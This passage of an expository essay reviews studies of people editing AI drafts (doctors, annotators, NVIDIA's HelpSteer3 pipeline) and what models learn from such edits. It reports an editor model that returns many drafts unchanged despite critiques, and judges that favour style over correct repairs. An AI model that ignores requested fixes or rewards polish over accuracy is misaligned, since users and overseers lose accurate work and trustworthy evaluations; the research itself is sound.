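Baumler and colleagues also consider a more innocent explanation, that the measure picks up features writers don't regard as part of their style. Nobody did the same task both by editing a draft and by writing unaided, so the comparison may be between an edited eulogy and an unaided apology, which would exaggerate the distance from a person's own style. This difference in tasks doesn't explain why edited texts by different people were so alike.

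The edits were often personal. People changed "assistance" to "help", added contractions, or cut "an amazing spirit, one whose generosity knew no bounds" down to "an amazing man". They also reported correcting facts in about 31% of the edited texts, although the model had worked from details they supplied. A model trained to imitate these revisions would still mostly be learning from its own text.

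Editing machine output is much older than language models. Baumler and colleagues trace it to work on machine translation in the 1990s, when researchers treated it as a way to improve quality and speed.

### Doctors who adopt the draft's content

Advice left over from a machine draft might harm a patient, though leftover wording does little harm. In *The effect of using a large language model*, Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024) asked six cancer doctors in Boston to answer messages from invented patients as they normally would, then to edit replies drafted by GPT-4 until they were fit to send. The doctors' own replies averaged 34 words, the drafts 169 and the edited drafts 160.

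Two other doctors recorded which of ten kinds of content each reply contained. The edited replies had nearly the same mix of content as the drafts, and a very different mix from the replies the doctors had written themselves. The drafts offered more education and self-care advice than the doctors' own replies, and less often told patients to come in or explained what the doctor would do next. So the doctors who edited drafts had largely adopted the drafts' choice of content as well as their wording.

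Agreement between the doctors also rose, from 0.10 for their own replies to 0.52 for the edited ones, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose because everyone started from the same draft, although developers often treat agreement between annotators as a sign of good data.

It is less clear whether patients would have been worse off. A 34-word reply may be all a busy doctor has time to write. Mass General Brigham, the hospital group, reports in its summary of the study that 58% of the drafts were acceptable without editing, and leaving an acceptable draft unchanged is not a bias. But in 11 of 156 assessments the doctors thought the draft could cause severe harm if sent unedited, and in one more they thought it could cause death. Most of the harmful drafts misjudged how urgent the problem was or what the patient should do about it, and the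 drafts and the doctors' own replies also differed in this area.

The draft's influence looks more helpful in a similar experiment in Seoul. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025), six emergency physicians wrote discharge notes for 50 cases, took an hour's break, and then edited a model's drafts for the same cases. On a scale from 0 to 1, the edited notes' overlap in wording was 0.83 with the drafts and 0.69 with the physicians' own earlier notes. One of the six physicians showed no reliable difference.

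Three other physicians rated all the notes without knowing where each came from. The untouched drafts scored highest for correctness, at 4.45 out of 5, followed by the edited notes at 4.38 and the notes written without a draft at 4.20. The drafts were also rated more complete than their edited versions, but less concise.

These differences are small, the raters agreed only weakly about correctness, and the correctness gaps were no longer significant when the researchers counted only each rater's first look at a case. Still, anyone who builds preference pairs from such edits automatically labels the revision as better than the draft. For these notes, that label would often have rewarded brevity and might sometimes have favored the less correct version.

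### Labels that drift towards the model

Annotators also supply labels, which developers use to train and score models. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested what happens when annotators see a model's suggestions first. In the main experiment, people read 200 quotes from conversations among New Yorkers about COVID-19 and marked which of 20 themes each touched on. Five people labelled each quote, and a theme counted if at least three chose it.

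Without suggestions, annotators chose 40% of the themes that GPT-4 had picked. When they could see GPT-4's choices, they chose 81% to 87% of them, depending on how the screen presented them. The number of quotes assigned to the theme "basing decisions on data" rose from 4 to 19, enough to change what a health department would conclude about why people got vaccinated.

The researchers then used the labels to grade GPT-4, as a developer might. They measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when the model adds themes people didn't choose or misses themes they did. The same GPT-4 answers scored 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions.

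Annotators moved towards whichever model's suggestions they saw. In a second run of the experiment, other annotators saw suggestions from Meta's Llama 3.1 instead of GPT-4, and their agreement with Llama's labels rose by about as much, from 0.44 to 0.79. The two models' labels agreed with each other at only 0.62, and where they disagreed, they can't both have been the better guide. Annotators may have learned from GPT-4 because it was right, but that is a poor explanation of the whole shift. The themes are a matter of judgement, so there is no answer key to settle whether GPT-4 was right.

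The annotators who saw GPT-4's suggestions seem to have been paying attention. They spent 66 to 79 seconds on each quote, compared with 54 for those without suggestions, although part of the extra time went on a question about how helpful the suggestions were. They failed simple comprehension checks about as often as the others and felt more confident in their answers. The annotators were crowdworkers with no special knowledge of the community, and Schroeder and colleagues leave open whether experts would resist the suggestions more.

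### Errors that reviewers let through

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested whether reviewers catch definite mistakes, which the comparisons above do not show. In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, they gave 20 primary care physicians 18 AI-drafted replies to patients and asked them to edit each one before sending it. Four drafts contained errors. One misspelt the name of a medicine, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccines, a third overlooked signs of a possible blood clot, and the last mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

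Between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians missed each of the four errors, according to a summary by the medical reference service epocrates. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that physicians missed two-thirds of the errors on average and that only one dealt with all four. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, 35% to 45% of the physicians sent the faulty drafts unchanged.

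At least 13 physicians missed each error, and at most 9 sent the draft untouched, so for every error, at least four physicians edited the reply but left the error in. In a training set, their versions would look as if someone had read the draft and improved it.

Most of the drafts were fine, and Biro and colleagues suggest that this made the physicians less vigilant. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the drafts and 75% thought them safe. Automation bias is a plausible explanation, but the study can't confirm it. Every physician worked from drafts, so we don't know how many would have missed the blood clot without them.

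In the Seoul experiment, Song, Park and colleagues found six drafts that left something out, then checked the notes the six physicians had written for the same cases without a draft. In 21 of those 36 notes, the physician had left out the same thing. Someone who looked only at the edited notes could easily have blamed the draft for omissions that the physicians would have made anyway.

Radiology offers cleaner tests, because researchers know what a scan should show. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews several. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale after seeing a rating they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had made up the ratings. The first ten were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

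When the suggested rating was correct, the least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly, and when it was wrong they rated 19.8% correctly. Experience helped, but even the most experienced fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The size of the drop won't carry over to ordinary work, where systems err far less often than 12 times in 40 and a mistake has consequences. Part of the drop also comes from losing a correct hint, because the figures compare wrong suggestions with right ones rather than with no suggestion.

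A smaller study in Sánchez's review does make that second comparison. Ten readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 mammography cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI had failed to flag, the median reader's detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The sample was small and the researchers had deliberately included many AI failures, but the readers usually found these cancers without the prompts.

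This is similar to the case of the report with the contradictory appendix. A summary that ignores the appendix shows nothing odd, just as an unflagged scan shows no warning. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith et al., 2026), a review of software that drafts clinical notes, explains that such errors may be especially hard to catch because the reviewer has to notice that something is missing.

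### When reviewers do correct drafts

Some reviewers catch most errors. Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, followed 217 notes that doctors had dictated and software had transcribed. Before review, 63.6% of the notes contained at least one clinically significant error, meaning one that could plausibly affect the patient's care. That share fell to 7.8% in the versions doctors signed.

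O'Kane and colleagues correctly credit this improvement to human review, but that term covers two groups of reviewers without distinguishing them. Professional transcriptionists went first and brought the figure down to 14.7%. The doctors, who are more like the reviewers in the other studies, then cut the number of significant errors from 41 to 21, catching about half of those that reached them.

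The task was also easier than checking a language model's draft, because a recording shows what the text should say and many speech-recognition errors look wrong at a glance, such as "cereal" for "serial". Language models produce fewer errors of that kind. Some of the errors that remained after both reviews were fluent. In one note, the software dropped "as needed" from a prescription for the opioid oxycodone, leaving a readable instruction to take it every four hours, and the doctor signed the note.

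One draft given to physicians in Seoul recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians deleted them, and the one who didn't was the least experienced. A single invented procedure is very little evidence, but it fits the idea that a false statement is easier to catch than an omission.

Other doctors kept a draft's pleasantries but changed its substance. Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*, studied physicians in San Diego who were answering their own patients. According to one draft, a patient with elbow pain might need an x-ray or physical therapy. The physician kept the opening sentence, about being glad that the patient's knee was better, and replaced the rest, writing that x-rays were unlikely to show much without an injury and that an examination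 should come first. In another reply, the physician kept the holiday greetings and wishes for a safe trip but rewrote much of the medical content.

Tai-Seale and colleagues present these as examples and didn't count how often physicians edited this way. Still, the San Diego physicians contrast with Chen and colleagues' doctors, likely partly because they knew their patients. Baumler and colleagues' participants also corrected facts, in drafts built on details they had supplied themselves. People seem fairly willing to overrule a draft when it contradicts something they already know, but they do much worse when they would have to find out whether it is right, as the appendix requires.

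### Which drafts people edit at all

People in experiments edit whatever draft the researchers give them, but people at work can ignore the draft and often do. Seventy-five health professionals in New York used AI drafts 19.4% of the time, according to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025). *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) lists trials in working hospitals where clinicians used from 12% to about 36% of drafts. In one of these trials, clinicians used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also describes low uptake and near-universal editing.

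Records from a hospital in Groningen suggest how this can be consistent with the evidence for anchoring. Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, analysed 919 replies by 100 clinicians, who saw a draft each time and could edit it or start from a blank page. They started from the draft in 58% of cases, but in more than half of those they discarded nearly all of it. In the rest, which made up a quarter of all replies, the typical clinician kept 86% of the draft's words. Replies that began from a blank page typically contained 16% of the draft's words.

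The Groningen clinicians tended either to discard a draft or to keep most of it. Keeping it saved them no significant time overall, because they spent longer reading before they began to type. The records can't show whether those who kept a draft had checked it and found it good or had trusted it without checking.

Training only on replies that are visibly based on a draft skews a developer's data, because it leaves out the cases where a professional looked at the model's draft and rejected it. Those cases may be the most useful, since the professional's own reply is closer to what an independent writer would produce. Pairing that reply with the rejected draft would make a preference pair with a large difference in substance.

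Lightly edited drafts can also make a model look better than it is. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026), a Dartmouth study of 146,000 messages between patients and primary care doctors, instead estimated the editing a draft needs by comparing it with the reply a clinician had actually written. Shryock reports in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* that drafts often created more editing work than they saved, partly because they were too long and skipped follow-up questions.

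But clinicians may not make all the edits that such a comparison requires. Chen and colleagues' doctors wrote 34 words on their own, yet they cut the 169-word drafts only to 160. A developer who measured quality by edit distance would conclude that the drafts were nearly what the doctors wanted.

### What might help

Having reviewers form their own view before they see the draft might reduce anchoring. Sánchez recommends something similar for diagnosis, but as an untested proposal. The closest evidence comes from the experiments in Boston and Seoul, where doctors wrote their own versions first to give the researchers a baseline. The draft still influenced their edits. Five of the six physicians in Seoul produced edited notes that were closer to the model's text than to their own earlier notes on the same patient.

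This isn't a proper test, because no group edited the drafts without writing first, and such a group might have stayed even closer to the drafts. The physicians also weren't told to reconcile the two versions. But it suggests that a developer who pays for an independent answer should keep it, rather than just hope it improves the edit. Where the answer and the revision differ on a fact, someone can check the source.

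Telling people that a suggestion comes from an AI system seems to have little effect on how much they rely on it. Schroeder and colleagues labelled the suggestions as AI-generated for one group of annotators, who accepted them about as readily as the others did. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice harmed their accuracy to a similar extent under both labels. Part of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a general habit of deferring to advice, which hiding the draft's origin wouldn't remove.

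Training reviewers doesn't always keep a model's errors from misleading them either. Another trial in Sánchez's review involved 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those shown a language model's suggestions with serious errors planted in them reasoned less accurately than those shown the unaltered suggestions. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it can't show whether the course reduced the damage.

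The findings on radiologists and the invented splint both suggest that more experienced reviewers do better, but these reviewers cost more. Zhou and colleagues' results suggest another option, which is to give the checking to someone whose main job is to check and who has access to a reliable source. A developer could also use Biro and colleagues' method and insert known errors into a small share of the drafts. This would show which kinds of error reviewers miss and how often, though it wouldn't by itself make them more careful.

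### From these edits to a trained model

None of these researchers trained a model on the edits they collected, so we can only infer what a model would learn from them. The people editing also differ from typical annotators in ways that could make their edits more or less careful. A doctor answering a real patient has more to lose from a mistake than someone paid to improve a chatbot's answer to a stranger, but also has more messages to answer and less time for each.

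The catch rates help show which training rule to prefer. Five of the 20 physicians in Biro and colleagues' study flagged the reply that mistook diabetic ketoacidosis for a stomach bug. That catch rate is seriously low for a clinic, but it is five times that of the imaginary reviewer who opens the appendix one time in twenty. If a developer fine-tuned a model on all 20 revisions, 15 of them would teach it the wrong diagnosis. If the developer instead trained the model to prefer each revision to its draft, the mistake would largely cancel out in those 15 pairs because it appears in both versions. The training signal about the diagnosis would then come mainly from the five corrections.

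That advantage depends on what the five physicians wrote. The model could learn to recognise the emergency from a reply that lists the warning signs and says to take the child to hospital, but if the reply only adds "see a doctor if symptoms get worse", the model could learn to attach that sentence to every message about a stomach bug.

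## One large dataset, from annotators to trained model

Unlike the researchers who studied doctors and annotators, NVIDIA trained models on the edits it collected. For *HelpSteer3*, it paid some people to criticise model answers and others to rewrite them, then trained one model to write critiques and another to edit answers. Its account is valuable mainly because it describes failures at almost every stage, which developers seldom do.

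### Collecting the critiques

The researchers took prompts from public collections of real chatbot conversations and had a mix of small and large models write two answers to each. Three to five annotators critiqued each answer in 2 to 10 sentences, starting with whether it was not, slightly, partially, mostly or perfectly helpful. They could look things up online but couldn't use a language model. Over 7,000 people in more than 80 countries took part.

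The researchers then kept the three critiques whose verdicts agreed most. They had read early critiques and concluded that outliers tended to be mistaken, for example when one person called an answer slightly helpful and four called it perfect. This rule is a reasonable way to remove careless work, but it works badly for finding hidden errors. In the summary example, the one annotator who opens the appendix would be the outlier, so the rule would discard the only critique that mentions the wrong conclusion. In the theory of coactive learning, rare corrections are eventually enough, but a filter like this can remove all of them.

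Even the critiques that survive can conflict. The dataset's catalogue page, NVIDIA's *HelpSteer 3*, shows three critiques of a JavaScript program meant to scramble a sentence by reversing its words and letters, then inserting extra letters. One annotator found a mistake in the last step. Another wrote that the program failed to reverse anything and ignored the user's limit of 20 words, although the code plainly reverses the text and applies the limit. The third called the code "fully correct". An editor given all three critiques couldn't follow them all.

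### Drafts too bad to edit

A separate pool of editors rewrote the answers using the critiques, but they never saw the worst answers. The researchers left out any answer that most annotators had called "not helpful", because it would need a complete rewrite, and any that most had called perfect. The final data contain critiques of 81,642 answers but edits of only 14,461, and the researchers don't say how much of the difference comes from these exclusions.

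The editor model gets an example of someone correcting the summary's wrong conclusion only if the annotators notice the error and still find the summary somewhat helpful. If they miss the error, an editor receives the draft with critiques of its opening and its date, and the wrong conclusion stays. If they all find it, they may well call the summary not helpful, and no editor receives it. The critic model loses less, because it can still learn from critiques of unhelpful answers.

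Artemova, Lucas and colleagues (2024) gave their editors a similar rule in *Beemo*. Their guidelines advised editors to change 20% to 40% of a text, and to reject it with a button marked "Too bad" if it needed more. They reasoned that a real user would then ask the model for a better answer. Editors were also supposed to discard a text if correcting its facts took substantial changes. An editor could therefore change orange to yellow in a model's list of the colours of the electronic game Simon, but a text that was wrong throughout would be dropped from the data.

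The editors didn't keep to the recommended range and changed about 70% of a text on average. They reported that rewriting whole sections could work better than patching them. Yet Artemova and colleagues found that the core content of the model's answer stayed the same even after heavy editing. People can apparently replace most of a draft's words and still keep its core content, so a large edit distance doesn't prove that an editor escaped the draft's influence. The researchers collected these edits to test software that detects machine-written text, and didn't train an editing model on them.

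### Editors who ignored the critiques

Many of the early edits for HelpSteer3 had little to do with the critiques because the editors changed whatever they thought needed changing. NVIDIA admits that it hadn't made clear to its vendor that edits had to follow the critiques. The vendor later had some of the work redone, which left 3,274 drafts with both a "bad" edit based on the editor's own judgment and a "good" edit that followed the critiques.

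Bad edits shortened the response by 122 characters on average, while good edits lengthened it by 33. The researchers attribute this to deleting text being less work than writing it. That fits the averages, but individual edits varied widely, with a standard deviation of more than 700 characters in both groups.

The researchers also looked at samples where editors had disagreed with the critiques, and found that the annotators who wrote the critiques were right much more often. They suspect that incentives explain the difference. An editor who accepts that a draft has a serious problem then has to fix it, whereas an annotator who points one out has no extra work. Experiments on doctors couldn't separate misplaced trust in a draft from a wish to save effort, and this result is some evidence for a wish to save effort. The comparison isn't clean, though, because the two groups differed in other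 ways. For instance, 44% of the edits to general prompts came from Mexico, compared with 3% of the critiques.

Using separate groups for critiques and revisions at least made the problem visible. If one person writes both, they can leave a fault out of the critique because it would take an hour to fix.

The labels "good" and "bad" refer only to whether the editor followed the critiques, and NVIDIA notes that a bad edit may still improve the answer. In one example from *HelpSteer3*, the prompt was just "Tourism marriage" and the draft described destination weddings. An annotator complained that a point about "unique experiences" was generic. The good edit removed only that point. The bad edit removed it along with another point, and added that some couples marry legally at home and hold a symbolic ceremony abroad to avoid paperwork. That addition is arguably the most useful advice in any of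 the versions, but it appears in the edit labeled bad.

A more worrying example begins with a user asking who makes Power Gum. The model names Power Gum LLC, and the user replies "No". In the draft, the model apologises and says it seems to have made this up. One annotator pointed out that Power Gum is a fishing accessory. The good edit again names Power Gum LLC as the maker of the chewing gum, then adds the fishing product. The bad edit says the model has no information about the maker. A model trained on this pair learns to prefer repeating a claim that the draft had withdrawn. NVIDIA presumably didn't regard the pair as a failure, since it chose the pair to illustrate the dataset.

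### What the edits added

Edits to code added 782 characters on average, far more than other edits. The researchers attribute this to comments, explanations and edge-case handling. Of these, only edge-case handling changes what a program does, and nobody measured how much of the growth came from it. The instructions probably contributed, since they encouraged annotators to say whether code had enough comments and followed a style guide.

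One published edit shows that the results can be mixed. A user had asked for an explanation of purchase patterns for airlines, with an example, and received almost nothing but database queries. The editor rewrote nearly the whole answer and improved its substance by explaining patterns such as booking times and seasonal demand. But the word "Conclusion" now appears in the final block of code, where it would cause an error. The editor also claimed in a note to have made the queries compatible with different databases, but one of the new queries uses a form of the DATEDIFF function that works in MySQL but not in PostgreSQL or SQL Server.

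When preparing the training data, the researchers used these notes, called change summaries, to infer which critiques each editor had used, since nobody had recorded that. They gave a Llama model each critique with the change summary, asked whether the summary addressed the critique, and dropped the critique if the answer was no. This method relies on editors' accounts of their changes without checking the revisions themselves. If an editor reports fixing a fault but doesn't, the training record pairs a critique of the fault with a revision that still contains it. From enough such records, a model could learn that a superficial fix is an acceptable response to a critique.

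### An editor model that copies

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on these records. The input was the prompt, the draft and the critiques, and the target was the human edit. The resulting editor returned about 30% of answers completely unchanged, even when the critiques named clear problems. The human editors hadn't done this. (Researchers at Google DeepMind saw a similar collapse while developing SCoRe, a method for teaching models to correct their own answers.)

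The researchers conjecture that the problem comes from SFT's loss, which is summed token by token. Human edits keep most of the draft, so a model can predict most tokens correctly by copying.

An invented example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose a draft has 400 tokens and a typical edit departs from it at 5 of those positions. Without any other information, the odds at each position are 395 to 5, or 79 to 1, in favour of copying the next token. SFT teaches the model to match these odds, giving it a 1.25% chance of starting an edit at every position, because a model that was certain of copying would incur a huge penalty at the five positions where the editor made a change.

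A model that sampled its tokens from these probabilities would start at least one edit in more than 99% of drafts. But NVIDIA's editor used greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. When copying is more likely than editing at every position, greedy decoding reproduces the entire draft.

A critique has to overturn those odds at a particular place. By Bayes' rule,

$$\text{odds of editing here}=\frac{1}{79}\times\frac{P(\text{critique}\mid\text{edit here})}{P(\text{critique}\mid\text{copy here})},$$

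so the critique must be more than 79 times as likely if an edit starts here as it would be otherwise. A comment that the date in the second sentence should be 2019 can do that. A comment that the response could be more concise fits an edit almost anywhere. Even if the model is sure that one sentence out of twenty has to go, each sentence has only about a 5% chance of being the one, and greedy decoding copies all twenty. Real models take in much more than this, and the researchers didn't measure any such odds, but the example explains how a model could ignore a clear request for changes without having misunderstood it.

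*Learning to Refine with Fine-Grained Natural Language Feedback* (Wadhwa, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) also suggests that a critique's precision matters. The team trained Llama models to remove factual errors from summaries, using critiques and corrections from GPT-4. Models trained on equal numbers of faulty summaries to correct and sound summaries to copy left between 74% and 99% of the test summaries unchanged.

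Copies made up half of their training examples, but that may not fully explain the result. Wadhwa and colleagues trained another editor only on faulty summaries, and gave it only summaries that a separate detector had flagged. Without critiques, the Llama 3 version still left roughly half of the flagged short summaries and four-fifths of the flagged longer ones unchanged. When the editor learned from critiques that quoted the faulty phrase, explained what was wrong and suggested a fix, it changed nearly all of them. Some of those changes were unnecessary, because only 54% of the sentences the detector flagged in the short summaries were faulty. The detector also missed about a third of the faulty sentences, so the editor had no critiques of those.

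Researchers who build grammar correctors met the same problem years earlier, since most words in a learner's sentence are already right. Junczys-Dowmunt and colleagues (2018), in *Approaching Neural Grammatical Error Correction as a Low-Resource Machine Translation Task*, changed the loss to

$$-\sum_t \lambda_t \log \pi(y'_t \mid y, y'_{<t}),$$

where $y$ is the original sentence, $y'$ the corrected one, and the weight $\lambda_t$ is 1 for a copied token and a larger constant for a changed one. In the invented example, a constant of 10 would cut the odds in favour of copying from 79 to 1 to about 8 to 1. *CUNI System for the Building Educational Applications 2019 Shared Task* (2019) presents this loss as a remedy for systems that settle on copying their input.

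Ignoring the copied tokens altogether seems to go too far, because an editing model also has to learn what to leave unchanged. *Mask the Correct Tokens* (2022) trained a model to correct speech-recognition errors and found that its error rate rose as more of the correct tokens were left out of the loss.

This kind of copying can happen only when the model's input includes the draft. But even when a model learns to answer from the prompt alone, SFT still trains it on every sentence the human editor kept.

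### Training the copying away

NVIDIA's researchers chose RL instead of a weighted loss. They first trained a reward model on the redone edits to score each good edit above both the bad edit of the same draft and the unchanged draft. The editor then wrote four edits for each prompt, and RL made the higher-scoring ones more likely. The reward model scores a response as a whole, so copying 395 of 400 tokens brings no reward by itself. After 45 training steps, the editor had stopped returning drafts unchanged.

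The unedited draft lost every comparison it appeared in, so the reward model was never trained on a case where the draft should have been left alone. That could produce an editor that makes unnecessary changes, and the way the researchers used the editor makes this more likely. The critic model wrote ten critiques of each answer. The system discarded any that called the answer perfect and passed up to three of the others to the editor. Even if nine critiques found nothing wrong, the tenth could still trigger a rewrite. When the critics were human, the researchers had treated a single critic who found fault when the others didn't as probably mistaken.

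The main tests used drafts by NVIDIA's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct. Versions of GPT-4 judged the results on three benchmarks: AlpacaEval, which has mostly easy prompts; MT Bench, which has harder ones and is scored out of 10; and Arena Hard, which has difficult prompts, many about code.

| System | AlpacaEval | MT Bench | Arena Hard | Mean length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited drafts | 57.6 | 8.98 | 85.0 | 2,200 |
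| Trained critic and editor, SFT only | 64.4 | 9.12 | 86.4 | 2,284 |
| Trained critic and editor, with RL | 62.8 | 9.16 | 87.0 | 2,614 |
| Trained editor without critiques, SFT only | 67.4 | 9.14 | 84.5 | 2,534 |
| Trained critic, drafting model as editor | 66.2 | 8.94 | 85.4 | 2,321 |
| Drafting model as critic and editor | 64.6 | 9.11 | 84.6 | 3,587 |

Ending the copying changed the scores little. Arena Hard rose from 86.4 to 87.0, well within the margin of error of about 1.5 points either way, and AlpacaEval fell slightly. If the SFT editor was ignoring clear problems in 30% of answers, one would expect a bigger gain from fixing them. Perhaps those problems were minor, the new edits did harm about as often as good, or the judge didn't notice the difference.

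The editor trained and run without critiques did best on the easy prompts. On the hard ones it scored 84.5, against 85.0 for the drafts it revised. This difference is also within the margin of error, so it isn't evidence of either harm or improvement. The researchers conclude that an editor needs targeted feedback when prompts are difficult. The matching editor with critiques scored 86.4, which supports that conclusion but doesn't establish it.

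Gains were much larger when the drafts came from a weaker model. With the trained critic and editor, Llama 3.3 70B rose from 62.4 to 74.8 on Arena Hard, and Gemma 2 27B from 47.5 to 76.2. Some of the improvement may reflect a stronger model rewriting a weaker one's answers. When the researchers trained 8-billion-parameter critics and editors on the human data and applied them to a model of the same size, its score fell from 18.3 to 15.8, so human edits alone don't guarantee a useful editor.

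### Critiques with nothing to act on

Only about two in ten of the critic model's critiques contained anything an editor could use. Many of the others only described the answer's quality. The critic probably learned this from people. In the wedding example, one of the two critiques the researchers kept for the editor credited the model with "a good effort" and suggested no change.

The researchers generated up to 64 critiques and favoured those with the most words such as "however", "improve" and "lack". Increasing the number of usable critiques from 2 to 16 raised the Arena Hard score from 87.0 to 89.0. These words show that a critique objects to something, but not that the objection is correct or concerns the worst problem.

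The best result in *HelpSteer3*, 92.7, came from a larger system that wrote eight drafts for each prompt, edited each with 16 usable critiques, and used another model to choose the best edited answer. Much of the gain came from choosing among answers rather than editing them. Choosing the best of 16 unedited drafts raised the score from 85.0 to 88.5. Editing brought it to 91.0 with a similar amount of computing, and a newer model for choosing the answer raised it to 92.7.

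The researchers also used the edited answers as SFT targets, so that a model could learn to write them directly. Llama 3.3 70B rose from 62.4 to 88.8 on Arena Hard, but the drafts behind those targets came from the stronger Nemotron model, so Llama may mostly have been imitating a stronger model. Nemotron itself, trained on edited versions of its own answers, rose from 85.0 to 88.4. Picking the best of 16 unedited drafts raised its score by about the same amount. The researchers didn't train a model on the best unedited drafts, a comparison that would have shown how much the edits contributed.

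### Did the answers get better?

For each of 50 new general prompts, three in-house annotators compared the ordinary Nemotron answer with one from the larger editing system. The researchers dropped six prompts for which at least one annotator considered both answers invalid. On the remaining 44, the edited answer was better 16 times, worse 7 times and about the same 21 times. Most of the differences were slight. If editing were as likely to make an answer worse as better, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 9% of the time, so the result is encouraging but weak evidence. The comparison also tests the whole system, including the choice among several edited answers.

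The annotators mainly cited better factuality, coherence and conciseness as reasons for preferring the edited answers, so some of the edits probably did correct facts. But nobody measured how many factual errors remained after editing, either in the human revisions or in the editor model's output. Arena Hard and AlpacaEval don't measure this either, because their judges compare an answer with another model's answer rather than with known facts. The published results would look much the same if the editor model fixed the errors that annotators tend to notice and polished the text around the others. Planting errors in the drafts, as Biro and colleagues did with physicians, would show how many the critiques miss and how many remain after the human and model edits.

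## Tests of whether critiques and judges reward substance or style

NVIDIA's annotators tended to prefer the edited answers to the unedited ones, but that preference alone doesn't show whether the cause was substance or style. In this kind of training, style can outweigh substance both when a reviewer chooses what to criticise or change and when a judge compares the results.

### What professional writers change

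In *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2025), Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu hired 18 trained creative writers to edit 1,057 paragraphs of fiction, travel writing and similar prose written by three language models. The writers made 8,035 edits and labeled nearly all of them with one of seven faults. Awkward wording accounted for 28%, poor sentence structure for 20%, unnecessary exposition for 18% and clichés for 17%. Purple prose, missing detail and inconsistent tenses made up the rest.

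About 74% of the edits replaced text with a passage of broadly similar length, while 18% mainly cut text and 8% mainly added it. Excluding deletions, 70% of the edits kept the original meaning according to a measure of semantic similarity, although the researchers admit their cutoff is fuzzy. A few edits changed the story. One draft gave a character "a brief reprieve from the unsaid words that floated between them". The editor wrote instead that she needed time to think, because she hadn't told them her boyfriend was black.

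In fiction, style is a large part of the substance, so removing a cliché is a substantive edit. Other writers also judged the edited paragraphs to be better. Twelve of the 18 writers ranked three versions of each of 200 paragraphs without knowing which was which. They ranked the writer-edited version first 65% of the time. Its average rank was 1.5, compared with 2.0 for a version the model had edited itself and 2.5 for the unedited draft. The rankers came from the same group as the editors and probably shared their tastes, but none of them ranked a paragraph they had seen before.

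After editing each paragraph, the writers scored the original draft and their own version out of 10. Higher-scoring drafts had needed fewer corrections for clichés and awkward wording than lower-scoring drafts, but about as many for unnecessary exposition and missing detail. Even for experts, an overall score seems to depend more on how the sentences sound than on how much substance the paragraph has.

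In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025), Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu used the edits to train judges. On pairs of paragraphs from the same project, GPT-4o agreed with the experts' preferences only 37.8% of the time, which is worse than chance. The new judge that performed best overall agreed 72.6% of the time. When the researchers applied the writers' edits to a draft one by one, this judge's median score rose by about 0.2 points out of 10 with each edit. A developer would want that for fiction, but a judge trained on similar edits to factual summaries would also raise its score for each improved sentence, whether or not the conclusion was right.

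Gooding, Lopez-Rivilla and Grefenstette (2025), in *Writing as a testbed for open ended agents*, asked three models how to improve 22 documents. The models tended to suggest additions and elaboration, whereas human editors more often cut, simplified or reorganised. An addition can contribute little. In one of Chakrabarty and colleagues' examples, a model asked to make a vague description more specific wrote that a man's face was "a topographic map of the city's corruption and neglect".

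### When a correct repair loses

Expert taste in fiction has no answer key. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, built a test that does have one. They took answers by OpenAI's o3 to 500 difficult prompts, mostly about programming, mathematics and logic, and had another model plant a fault in each. It did this in four ways, which gave 2,000 faulty answers:

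- It swapped cause and effect, so that raising interest rates caused high inflation.
- It left out a crucial detail. A database command that should delete inactive users lost its condition and would delete everyone.
- It replaced a name or number with a plausible wrong one, such as one programming library for another.
- It inverted a piece of logic, so that an installation would go ahead only for people without administrator rights.

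A model then revised each faulty answer twice, once with no comment and once with a short comment, written in the style of a hurried user, that explained how to fix the fault. The researchers ran this test with a large model, Gemini 3 Flash, and a small one, Qwen3-8B. They repeated it with 1,000 complaints from real conversations.

As a checker, Gemini 3.1 Pro read the comment and decided whether each revision had addressed it. As a judge, it chose the better of the two revisions without seeing the comment. Its judging instructions listed accuracy first. The last column below covers only the cases where the revision made with feedback fixed the fault and the other one didn't.

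| Faults | Revising model | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge chose the fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | Large | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% of 205 |
| Planted | Small | 42.7% | 77.9% | 80.9% of 574 |
| Real | Large | 70% | 89% | 34% of 215 |
| Real | Small | 26% | 53% | 54% of 274 |

(The paper is inconsistent about the small model's repair rates on planted faults. Its detailed results give 49.2% and 80.8%.)

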